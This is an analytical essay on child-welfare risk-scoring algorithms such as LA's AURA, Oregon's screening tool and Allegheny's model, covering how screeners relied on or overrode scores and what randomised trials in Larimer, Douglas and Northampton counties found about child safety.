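AURA would have flagged 171 of the 225 children who came to serious harm, or 76%. Flagged children would have been nearly 30 times as likely to come to serious harm as the rest. Fostering Reform adds that the top 20% of referrals contained 83% of the serious events. Together, these figures imply an AUC of about 0.85 even if the tool ranked children no better than chance within each of these bands. The second version of Allegheny's tool, which the county considered good enough to use, had an AUC of 0.76. The two tools predict different events, so the figures do not show that AURA was better. But AURA produced so many false positives because serious harm was so rare, not because it ranked children badly.

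Whether 3,829 false positives are too many depends on what the agency does with a flag. The county would have had to act on about 23 flags to reach one child who would otherwise have come to serious harm. That might be reasonable if acting means having a supervisor reread the file, but it would be indefensible if it means taking the child from home. Nash feared that so many flags would overwhelm the department. He also described the false positives as children "who were not at risk for a negative outcome", though the test could show only that they had no serious event on record.

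AURA was "never used on any actual cases", according to WitnessLA, which published a critic's account of the project, so nobody suffered from a wrong score. The county learned of the fault because SAS compared the scores with what had already happened to the families. A social worker who had received the scores without that comparison might well have believed the 76% figure. She would have seen about 22 of every 23 flagged children come to no recorded harm, but she could have credited her own quick action.

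In May 2017, Nash told the county's board of supervisors that the department was no longer pursuing AURA. He objected to its secrecy and its false positives, and recommended that any later tool have a transparent design and independent evaluations of its results.

### A correct warning that changed little

The board had asked for Nash's report after the death of Yonatan A., an 11-year-old whose mother was accused of killing him. In all four investigations during his life, the county's existing tool, the SDM risk assessment checklist used across California, had rated the family as having a high risk of another referral. Nash concluded that the tool "got it right".

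The county's records suggest why a correct rating might make no difference. Nash reported what happened to children in families rated high or very high risk, again among referrals that ended badly.

| Allegation | Case opened | No case opened |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | 304 | 167 |
| Not substantiated | 5 | 162 |

The checklist's manual recommended opening a case for high-risk families whether or not the allegation was substantiated. The county opened one for 65% of children in these families if the allegation was substantiated and for 3% if it was not. This was partly because a 2010 local policy memo had told staff never to open a case for a child without a substantiated allegation.

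Nash also cited a 2012 review in which the county's special investigation unit identified the use of the checklist as a contributing factor in 9 of 15 cases with bad outcomes, mainly because workers had filled it in wrongly or late or had overridden its result. The tool's scoring had worked in a statewide validation study, in which 13.4% of very-high-risk families and 1.5% of low-risk families later had a child removed after a new investigation. A review of individual deaths and a comparison of ratings with decisions revealed that the agency's rules prevented staff from acting on the result, which a validation study of this kind cannot show.

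### The second Los Angeles model

State officials were already working on a more open "glass box" model with the Children's Data Network, the university research group headed by Putnam-Hornstein. California later abandoned the idea of a statewide tool from her team after spending $195,273 on a two-year grant, according to the Associated Press. But in August 2021 Los Angeles began piloting another model developed with the network, the Risk Stratification Model, in three of its regional offices. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* links the pilot to the deaths of three children whose families the county had dealt with many times.

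The new model differs from AURA in what it predicts and in who uses the result. It sorts open investigations by the probability of future involvement with the child welfare system. That outcome is much more common than death or serious injury, so a smaller share of flags should be false alarms, but a flag is also a less direct sign of danger. The county says the model is meant to direct supervisors' attention to the families who need it most. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification One Year Update* (2022) also lists reducing errors in investigations as an aim, and the department's *DCFS Shares Risk Stratification Pilot Insights, Data Online* describes the intended result as "enhanced support" for families. Eckerd had recommended a similar arrangement in Illinois, in which experienced staff would receive the scores and review cases with the caseworker.

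The county considers the pilot a success. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) reports significant improvements in child safety, based on deaths, near-deaths and new reports between August 2021 and December 2023. It also says the tool helped managers decide which cases to spend time on. On this basis, the department decided in September 2024 to adopt the model permanently and extend it to three more offices later that year, which would bring the total to six of its 20 offices.

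This evidence is modest. The announcement does not give the size of the improvement, although the county published data separately. Deaths are so rare that the number in three offices could fall by chance, and much else could have changed between 2021 and 2023. The research group that had helped develop the model also worked on the analysis, so the analysis was not the independent evaluation Nash had wanted. However, the county brought in Mathematica, an outside research organisation, to collect information from staff in the pilot offices.

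Supervisors will find it difficult to judge this model from experience, even if they follow every family. If it flags a family, the county provides drug treatment and childcare, and nobody reports the family again, the score will look like a false alarm because the help worked. Supervisors can tell a wrong prediction from a successful response only by comparing such families with similar ones who did not receive the extra support.

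### Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool

Oregon's screeners, like Allegheny's, used a score that predicted removal. Oregon DHS described the tool as accurate and equitable. It had used a statistical method, which its *Safety at Screening Research Brief* calls a "fairness correction", to correct for bias in the historical data. Oregon did not share the scores with families.

In May 2022, weeks after the Associated Press published concerns about racial bias in Allegheny's tool, Oregon's agency announced that it would stop using its own. New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reported that Senator Ron Wyden, who had raised the same concerns with the agency, welcomed the decision in a statement that referred to "untested algorithms". These events do not establish that anyone had found the Oregon scores to be biased.

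In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022), an agency representative named Sunderland denied that the press coverage had anything to do with the decision. Oregon had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process with Structured Decision Making, the set of checklists that Los Angeles was using, and the switch was due on June 30, 2022. Sunderland said that the checklist uses information about the specific family, while the score was based on aggregate child welfare data, so the agency could not combine them.

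This explanation is only partly convincing. An agency could show a screener both the checklist answers and a risk score, even if the checklist had no place for the score. The contrast between specific and aggregate information is also weaker than it sounds, because a predictive model also uses information about the family, and the SDM risk assessment was itself developed from data on past families. A more practical reason to prefer a single procedure is that two procedures can conflict. If the checklist recommends closing a report and the score is 19, the screener needs a rule for resolving the conflict.

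Child Welfare Monitor, which favours predictive tools, suspects that hostile coverage influenced Oregon after all and complains that the Associated Press seemed eager to take credit. The order of events fits that suspicion, but it also fits the agency's account, since a plan from 2021 would have reached its final stage at about that time. Oregon's decision is therefore poor evidence that the tool was inaccurate or biased, and it isn't evidence that the tool worked either. Wyden overlooked the agency's own analysis when he used the word "untested", but that analysis does not replace an outside check.

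If the scores had been biased, screeners could hardly have noticed. A screener who sees a score of 17 for one family and 12 for another cannot tell whether the difference comes from the families' histories or from a fault in the model. Someone has to compare scores with outcomes for large groups of families to detect a bias.

In his report on Los Angeles, Nash noted that the new procedure's SDM tools were also proprietary, and that critics called them a "black box" because users could not see how the designers had weighted the answers. For this reason, many workers did not trust the tools. Replacing a predictive model with a checklist makes decisions easier to follow only if the agency also discloses how the checklist turns answers into a result.

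The same agency also paused a pilot algorithm meant to help decide when children in foster care could return to their families. It had explored three others: one to estimate a child's risk of death or severe injury, one to assess whether a child should enter foster care, and one to suggest where to place the child. A state can abandon several predictive projects without leaving much evidence about whether any of them would have worked.

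### New Zealand and Denmark

Vaithianathan's prototype in New Zealand was meant to predict confirmed maltreatment, but no frontline worker there used it to make decisions about families. A minister had objected that "These are children, not lab rats," and the government abandoned the plan after documents revealed the objection.

Emily Keddell, a professor of social work at Otago University, criticised the model on other grounds, concluding that it would probably have led officials to flag more Māori families and so reinforced existing inequalities. She could make this argument before anyone used the tool, because if a model learns from officials' findings, an outsider can ask which families officials have tended to investigate. Vaithianathan replied that she and her collaborators were open to criticism from the community, and that agencies should listen to critics and make the decision themselves.

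The minister's remark raises a difficulty about testing. To validate a model on new cases, researchers have to score children and wait to see which of them come to harm. If they tell nobody about the high scores, they may fail to help children in danger. If they tell someone, the resulting help may change the outcomes and spoil the test. Los Angeles avoided this problem by testing AURA on old records, but old records cannot show how well a tool works on live data, which caused much of the trouble in Illinois, or how workers will use the tool.

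Danish researchers also got good results from old records. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, analysed 195,639 referrals about 102,309 children from April 2016 to December 2017. They built four models of increasing complexity to predict which children authorities would remove from home. The best had an AUC above 0.87, well above those of the American screening tools, so extensive background records can rank Danish children accurately by their chance of removal. But the AUC implied for AURA was close to this, and AURA's flags were wrong about 96% of the time. An agency considering such a model would also need to know how many children it would flag for each one whom authorities later removed, which an AUC does not show.

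## What do workers do with a score they do not understand?

A worker *over-relies* on a risk score when she follows it even though information available to her shows that it is wrong. She *under-relies* on a score when she sets it aside and it would have improved her decision. Over-reliance can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a program's recommendation without checking it. Under-reliance can come from *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to ignore a program after seeing it make mistakes.

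De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide over-reliance into errors of omission, such as closing a report about a child in danger because the child has a low score of 4, and errors of commission, such as sending an investigator to a safe home because the child has a high score of 19. Workers can also rely on scores too little. In Larimer County, Grimon and Mills found more signs of harm in the hospital records of children with higher scores, so a worker there who ignores the scores discards information about harm.

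Workers can override a score for reasons other than under-reliance. A screener may believe a score of 19 and still close the report because an investigator looked into the same facts last month. She may also follow a score that she does not believe. Researchers therefore cannot detect under-reliance or over-reliance just by counting how often workers' decisions match the scores.

Most research on how people use algorithms comes from laboratory tasks or paid online tasks, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The participants have no queue of calls and no responsibility for a real child. Studies of working screeners in Allegheny and Douglas counties are a better guide, although the researchers had much less control over the conditions.

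### Allegheny's miscalculated scores

A fault in Allegheny's software created something close to an experiment. For more than two years, some database queries returned a zero instead of a count or a "yes", so a family with four earlier referrals could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores screeners saw with scores recalculated from the correct inputs. They excluded reports the county must investigate by law and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017.

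Among referrals that showed a score from 11 to 15, screeners screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others, so they were not simply obeying the score. They also resisted some mistaken "mandatory screen-in" flags. This flag worked much like the high-risk protocol. Staff screened in 66% of all referrals with the flag, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

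The gap between 60% and 30% shows that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but it does not show that anyone noticed an error. Nobody had told them about the fault. Families with underestimated scores had, by definition, worse records than other families with the same displayed score, so a screener who read only the files and never looked at the score would also have investigated them more often.

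There is separate evidence that the screeners did not ignore the tool. In a later paper that is also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared decisions before and after its launch. Screeners had investigated 65% of the referrals that would have deserved the flag before the tool existed, and they investigated 77% of such referrals afterwards. For all other referrals, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. There was no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so the tool probably caused the change. (The overall screening rate after the launch is about 45% in the first paper and 57% in the second, so only comparisons within the same paper are meaningful.)

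The flag itself can explain little of this change, because it was usually missing when it should have appeared.

| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

Screeners investigated about the same share of the referrals in the top row whether or not they saw a flag. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these referrals still showed fairly high scores. They also suggest the tool's arrival may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool influenced decisions partly by changing what screeners looked for in the records.

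Of the 10,946 scores in this analysis, 22% were exactly right, 53% were too low and 24% were too high. Most of the errors were small. Among referrals with the same correct score, after adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. That is enough to raise a 50% chance to 63%. These families probably had worse problems than even the correct score indicated, and the screeners could tell from the call or the records, since a lower score is unlikely to have made them more worried. After investigating, the county was also considerably more likely to offer these families services or reopen an old case.

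Scores that were too high had a much smaller effect, except when they produced a flag. The odds that staff would investigate a mistakenly flagged referral were about 2.4 times as high as for a similar referral with a correct score and no flag, and these investigations less often led to services. Errors of commission would produce this pattern, but the result comes from the 41 referrals in the table and did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. If the 57% in the first paper also comes from about 41 referrals, chance could have moved it by 15 percentage points in either direction, so the gap between 57% and 66% is weak evidence that anyone recognised the mistaken flags.

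The recalculated scores may also be slightly misleading, because case files change after a call, for example when an investigator identifies a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation adds damaging information to a file, the recalculated score goes up, and the original score looks too low because the screener chose to investigate. Fogliato and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores, which is plausible since the false zeros were the main problem. But any such effect would make the screeners look somewhat better at compensating for errors than they were.

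The screeners could compensate without knowing the model's weights. They had heard the caller, and they could open the county's records, where the counts were still correct. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. But they would have had less protection against a mistake in the records themselves. If a clerk had entered another woman's jail term under the mother's name, the error would have distorted the score and misled the screener.

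### New and experienced screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had never made these decisions without a score would compensate as well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied this using Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. The other 49, mostly temporary staff, together handled a quarter of the referrals.

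The three groups of screeners received cases with similar displayed scores, averaging 13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for the other two groups. But senior screeners sent more families for investigation at almost every score, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the allegations, the ages of the people involved and other facts about the case. The decisions of less experienced screeners followed the score more closely.

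Screeners investigated more often when the displayed score was too low. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well they compensated, which is mildly reassuring about newcomers. Newcomers could open the same records as their senior colleagues, and that may have mattered more than having worked without a score. However, with 11 senior screeners, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

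It is also unclear why newcomers' decisions were closer to the score. They may have relied on it more because they had less experience. Or they may have learned the job in an office that already used the tool, and come to weigh family history roughly as the model does. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of actual maltreatment, so they could not establish which group made better decisions. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which may account for some of the extra investigations.

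Child welfare offices lose workers often, and the senior workers who leave learned to decide without a score. If newcomers continue to follow the score more closely than senior workers do, its influence will grow without anyone deciding that it should.

### What Allegheny's workers believe about the tool

Records of decisions do not show what workers were thinking. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. The study is therefore better evidence of what workers believe than of how often they act on those beliefs.

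Nobody had explained the model to the workers in detail, so they investigated it themselves. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool. Some ran it once with a particular relative on the referral and once without, then compared the scores. Many of their theories about the model were right, but not all.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals raise the score | It gave them a positive weight |
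| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | It had used the allegation's category since 2018 |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | It had not used benefits records since November 2018 |
| More people on the referral raise the score | More parents or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely true |

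A worker who is wrong about how a score is produced can distrust it without good reason. One supervisor thought high scores came largely from records such as public assistance and criminal history, and objected that such records did not show that a child was being maltreated. The objection about public assistance applied only to the tool's first version, so the supervisor was discounting current scores partly because of a fault that no longer existed.

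Some workers discovered that they were wrong about what affected the score. A screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then added two new ones to a referral and saw the score go up. Others became more confused. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run, with no apparent change to the inputs. Several workers concluded from such experiences that the tool was unreliable. Someone who cannot find out why a score has halved has reasonable grounds for doubting it, though this doubt could be mistaken for algorithm aversion.

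Workers also had information the model lacked. In one case, the tool gave a low score, but the caller described worrying facts about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit, so the staff screened the referral in. In other cases, screeners thought that a long list of referrals came from separated parents reporting each other, or that a caller had misunderstood a family from another culture.

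Some of this knowledge justifies departing from the score more than the rest does. The visiting relative was new information. In another case, a screener disregarded a parent's criminal history because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life. The score may already have reflected some of this, since several of the model's features cover only recent events. The screener could not know how much, so she could not tell whether she was correcting the score or making the same allowance twice.

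### Pressure to agree

Workers sometimes followed scores they did not believe. Allegheny's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. No one had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but several felt they had exceeded it in some months. A supervisor who overrides the protocol must also write an explanation. The designers meant this to encourage reflection, but workers found it tedious and doubted anyone used what they wrote. Some had received replies that only explained why the score was right.

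Some screeners and supervisors said they occasionally went along with a high score against their own judgment. One supervisor described helping screeners through such cases because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Screeners and supervisors were also under pressure to close referrals, because investigators complained about unnecessary visits. The researchers watched a supervisor close a referral that scored 13, partly to spare investigators the work.

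Workers did not always describe their reliance on the score accurately. One screener said the score had never changed her recommendation. The researchers then saw her switch from screening a referral out to screening it in after a high score appeared. She said she had to recommend screening it in, although the score was too low to trigger the protocol. An interviewer who had only asked about her decisions would have recorded that the tool did not influence them.

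All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped them when they were unsure. One screener also followed it more often when in a hurry. Using the score to settle close cases is sensible if it adds information, but using it to save time is more worrying, because a hurried worker is less likely to open the records that would reveal a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure increased people's over-reliance on software.

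Staff elsewhere had similarly mixed views. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, conducted 26 interviews and 11 focus groups at two county agencies. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as an extra source of information and accountability. But staff said they had a limited understanding of it, and that it fit poorly with the referral and with legal requirements and was hard to use in group decisions.

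### The Douglas County meetings

In Douglas County, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. As part of a randomised trial, the county gave some teams access to the score and let researchers film the meetings. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals. The caseworkers knew they were being filmed and may have behaved differently as a result, but they were discussing real families.

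The teams spent about 12 minutes on an average referral. They looked up the family's history, read the new report and discussed it, and only then opened the score if they had access to one. This order keeps the score from influencing the team's first judgment, but it also means the team already has an opinion to defend when it sees the score.

When the score agreed with the team's opinion, the team noted the agreement and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw caseworkers question a score that matched their own assessment. Caseworkers usually dismissed scores near the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and a team that was undecided about a complicated case found an 8 no help at all.

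A middle score contains more information than these teams recognised. Children in Douglas County with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, so an 8 meant removal was unlikely. The display included these removal rates, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. The undecided team could have treated the 8 as a mild reason to close the report, while remembering that the score did not account for the new allegation.

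The longest discussions followed scores that contradicted the team's decision. Caseworkers then looked for faults in the tool and seldom reconsidered their decision. They said that it placed too much weight on old events, was too sensitive to particular risk factors, or lacked information about the family's situation. In one suspected neglect case, the team chose to close the report despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the score was inflated because the child was not malnourished, had at least small pieces of soap, and had eventually got home from school.

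Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and in both cases the score led the team to reconsider a concern that was already in the report. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse because it lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable with this, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral.

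Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions. In their logistic regression, each extra point on the score changed the log odds of an investigation by −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.72. If there were no link, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 72% of the time. The estimate is considerably uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. At the upper end, the odds of an investigation would be three times as high for a child who scored 20 as for one who scored 1. Only some of the 207 referrals went to teams that had the score, and the researchers do not say how many.

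The regression is also an indirect test of influence. Caseworkers might agree with a score they never saw, because they read much of the same history. They might also take the score seriously but often disagree with it because the new allegation suggested a different level of risk. The transcripts are better evidence that the score seldom changed a decision, since they show what the teams decided before and after opening it.

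### False beliefs about the inputs

Douglas County's caseworkers had received three hours of mandatory training, where they were told that the model used records of earlier child welfare referrals and public benefits but not the current report. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials, and their explanations of surprising scores often contradicted the training.

The most common mistake was to assume that the model used parents' criminal records, because the teams had those records in front of them. In one case, a caseworker thought that a score was probably low because the only event in the family's history was a drink-driving charge, but the model could not have counted that charge. In another case, the new report described parental drinking but said the parents had been sober for two weeks. The caseworkers guessed that the score was too high "probably because of the alcohol".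 Earlier referrals might have mentioned alcohol, but nothing in the new report could have raised the score.

A caseworker may underestimate the risk to a child if she wrongly believes that the model has already counted a father's recent assault conviction. She will see no reason to raise her own estimate above the score. Her mistake would not show up as an override, because she would be agreeing with the score.

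The caseworkers were right, however, that a family without a history would tend to score low even if the new report was serious, so they had good reason not to rely on a low score alone. In one case, a child had been injured in an altercation with the mother, and a caseworker noted that the team would assign the referral for investigation whatever the score, because the tool had no information about the injury.

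### Good judgment or rationalisation?

The Allegheny evidence suggests that workers use real information that the score lacks, but the Douglas County transcripts suggest that they invent reasons to dismiss a score after it contradicts their judgment. Both can be true, because a worker can make a good decision about a family and still explain the score badly. Allegheny's screeners compensated for miscalculated scores by reading the files and listening to callers, which did not require them to understand how the model worked. An override deserves more credit when the worker's reason is a fact about the family than when it is a guess about the algorithm.

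Even some of the facts that teams cite are weaker reasons than they seem. A Douglas County team closed a report that scored 19, saying that the family's earlier problems were in the past, but the model uses past problems to predict later removals. The team also gave a better reason, which was that the agency had already investigated those problems. In four other cases, teams closed reports because social workers were already in touch with the family or the parents already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. These were good reasons too, although they do not show that the score was wrong.

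The habit of questioning only unwelcome scores is harder to defend. An invented example shows how it affects a team's estimates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 referred children are in danger, and 60 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900 get a high score.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Low score | 40 | 720 | 5% |

A team that leans towards closing these reports correctly puts each child's risk at 10% before it sees any scores. It should raise its estimate to 25% after a high score and lower it to 5% after a low one. If it accepts the low scores but explains away the high ones, it will put the risk at 5% for 760 children and leave it at 10% for the other 240. Its estimates then imply that 64 of the 1,000 children are in danger, when 100 are. The team has become more confident that it can close reports, and no set of scores could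 have made it less confident.

The two counties, and the studies of them, also differed in ways that may explain some of the contrast. The Douglas County researchers recorded the first months of a new tool, which teams opened only at the end of a discussion and could ignore without asking anyone. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to go against the highest scores. The Allegheny studies compared thousands of decisions without recording anyone's reasons, so they could not have detected rationalisation. The Douglas County researchers recorded reasons but did not establish which decisions were right.

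Better evidence could show whether caseworkers who disagree with a score are using good judgment or rationalising. One test is already possible in Douglas County, where teams discuss a case before they see its score. If a caseworker mentioned a fact in that discussion and cited it again after seeing the score, it was probably part of her reasoning. If she complained about the tool only after seeing that the score differed from her own judgment, the complaint was more likely an excuse. Researchers could also check whether she would have made the same complaint about a score that matched her judgment.

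Allegheny could test the explanations that its supervisors write when they override the protocol. If a supervisor blames a high score on the father's old record, an analyst can recalculate the score without the father. If the score drops a lot, the supervisor was right about the cause, though the father could still be a danger. If the score barely changes, the explanation was wrong.

An experiment would be more conclusive. Giving workers false scores for real families would be unethical, but researchers could take closed referrals, raise or lower some of the scores at random, leave the rest of each file unchanged, and ask workers to decide the cases again. If workers detect errors, they should override the altered scores more often than the correct ones, even when both differ from their first opinion by the same number of points. If they are only defending that opinion, they should override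 both equally often. Workers might behave differently when a real child is at risk, so researchers should also find out what happens to children after real overrides. Where calls reach screeners more or less at random, researchers could compare screeners who investigate the same number of families but override the score at different rates, and use hospital records to see whose screened-out children later come to more harm.

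## Does giving workers the score protect children and reduce unequal treatment?

Workers can misunderstand a score and still make better decisions with it than without it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare children whose workers could see the score with similar children whose workers could not. In trials in three counties, researchers decided at random who saw a score. Other researchers have compared morning meetings with afternoon ones, or the years before and after a launch, and they have to rule out other explanations for any difference.

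### The trial in Larimer County

The best evidence that the score protects children comes from Grimon and Mills, whose trial in Larimer County ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Every weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers discussed the latest reports. After the team heard the caller's allegation, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool, which displayed scores for only about half the households. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, so the researchers could compare families whose workers always had access to the score with families whose workers never did.

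Using the tool was optional, but teams recorded a score for 73% of the children for whom one was available, and they may have looked at other scores without recording them.

Grimon and Mills then compared the two groups on their harm index, which combines six kinds of hospital visit. The index averaged 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose workers could see the score (p = 0.046). The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.10 to almost none, so the true effect could be twice the estimate or negligible. The estimate is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

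| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Preventable emergency | 14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 8 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Deliberate injury | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results also overlap, because a child with a broken arm can count under both "urgent" and "injury". The estimated fall in injury visits was 29% in an earlier version of the paper and 21% in the February 2026 version, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

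Before the trial, the researchers registered the six kinds of visit they would study, but not how they would combine them. Four other ways of combining or counting the visits gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.10, so the result does not depend on one formula, though it is close to the significance threshold under all of them.

Much of the benefit seems to have gone to a few children in extreme trouble. About 1.5% of the children without a score had an index in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% of those with one, a difference of roughly 20 children. The typical child in that worst 1% had an urgent hospital visit every three months. The group also included most of the children with a doctor's record of maltreatment, so the score may have helped workers reach the children who needed them most. But the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and a result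 based on roughly 20 children could look quite different in another trial.

The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families do not seem to have stopped going to hospital. Workers tried but failed to look up the score for 11% of the children who should have had one, and these children did no better than the control group. Both results are what one would expect if the score itself made the difference.

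There were errors in assigning families to the two groups. The developers' software overwrote some assignments, so Grimon and Mills left out 238 children. A later correction moved 80 children from the control group to the group with scores. If the researchers assume that none of those 80 would have had a harmful hospital visit, which is the worst case for the tool, the estimated effect shrinks to 0.041 and the p-value rises to 0.10. The errors do not overturn the result, but they are another reason to treat it as probable rather than established.

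### Better decisions without following the score

Workers investigated about 30% of the children in each group. They were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the scores. An invented example shows how a score could protect children without changing either of these rates.

Suppose a county receives reports about 100 children. Fifty have high scores, and 10 of those children are in serious danger. The other 50 have low scores, and 4 of them are in serious danger. The agency has time for 30 investigations and divides them equally between the two groups.

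| | High-scoring children investigated | Low-scoring children investigated | Endangered children reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 15, of whom 4 are in danger | 15, of whom 1 is in danger | 5 |
| With the score | 15, of whom 7 are in danger | 15, of whom 2 are in danger | 9 |

The investigation rates are identical in the two rows, but in the second row workers choose better among children with similar scores.

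Grimon and Mills tested whether this happened in Larimer by looking at the children whom workers did not investigate. Families were randomly assigned, so both groups should have faced the same danger at the start, and the agency did little or nothing for most families it screened out. If the screened-out children in one group later suffered less harm, workers in that group were probably better at recognising which families were safe. The harm index of screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when workers had the score, although the p-value was about 0.07.

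Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the screening team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Investigators did not normally know the score, so it gave them no reason to look harder for injuries.

The teams' notes suggest how the score changed their discussions. When a score was available, 63% of the notes mentioned siblings or custody, compared with 59% without one. Words about timing, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate", appeared in 69% of the notes, compared with 65%. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could focus on whether the new allegation meant something had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

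The researchers express this idea as a formula for the worker's estimate of a child's risk:

estimate = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × risk suggested by the case

γ = variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of the noise)

The noise is everything that makes a case look more or less dangerous than it is, such as an overlooked record. Variance measures how widely values are spread. When the noise is large, γ is close to zero and the worker does best to assume each child is near the average. As the noise shrinks, γ approaches one and she can rely more on what she sees in the case.

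Suppose the average risk is 10 and the details of one case suggest 30. If true risk and noise have equal variances, γ is 0.5 and the worker should estimate 20. If seeing the score helps her read the case more carefully and cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, γ rises to 0.8 and she should estimate 26. Her estimate moves closer to what the case details suggest, even if the child's score is low. The formula assumes that the tool reduces noise, so it explains how the result could have happened but is not further evidence that it happened that way.

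The size of the effect is harder to explain. By the paper's estimates, workers with the score left safer children uninvestigated than the control group did, so the children they investigated must have been in more danger. A rough calculation from the 0.06 figure puts the extra danger at about 0.14 standard deviations per investigated child. Yet the overall reduction of 0.05 implies that these children ended up with slightly less recorded harm than the children investigated in the control group, so the investigations would have had to prevent all the extra harm. That is possible if a few visits stopped very serious maltreatment, but it is a lot to expect, and the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

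Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any score, high or low, reminded workers to consider the family's history, so it is unclear how much the number itself mattered. Workers opened the tool for the control group too and found no score, so opening it cannot explain the difference. A future trial could separate the two explanations by showing some teams a score and others only a reminder to read the history.

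Making workers follow the score would not clearly have protected more children. Grimon and Mills calculated what might have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest predicted risk. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would have been worse off if the algorithm skipped a family that workers had investigated. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among screened-out children who scored 20, the average harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when workers had no score, but only about 0.1 above it when they did. Requiring an investigation of every child who scored 20 would therefore have added many visits for a modest gain.

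### The trials in Douglas and Northampton counties

The Douglas County trial, which also produced the transcripts of caseworkers' meetings, cannot confirm or contradict the Larimer result. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman reported on it in 2022. According to Grimon and Mills, the three found that discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to children. The pandemic had disrupted the trial, and its design made lasting effects hard to measure.

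In Douglas County, chance determined which teams had the score on which days, so a team could discuss a family's first report without the score and another team could discuss the next report with it. If half of all meetings had the score, a family with three reports had a 1 in 8 chance of never being discussed with one. Most families with several reports would therefore have been discussed with a score at least once, including many who began in the control group. This design can show how a score affects the decision made that day, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether children are safer a year later.

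The newest trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), gave the score to a different group, supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, and only some supervisors had the score in their case records. Having the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. Callers also made fewer reports of maltreatment about the children afterwards.

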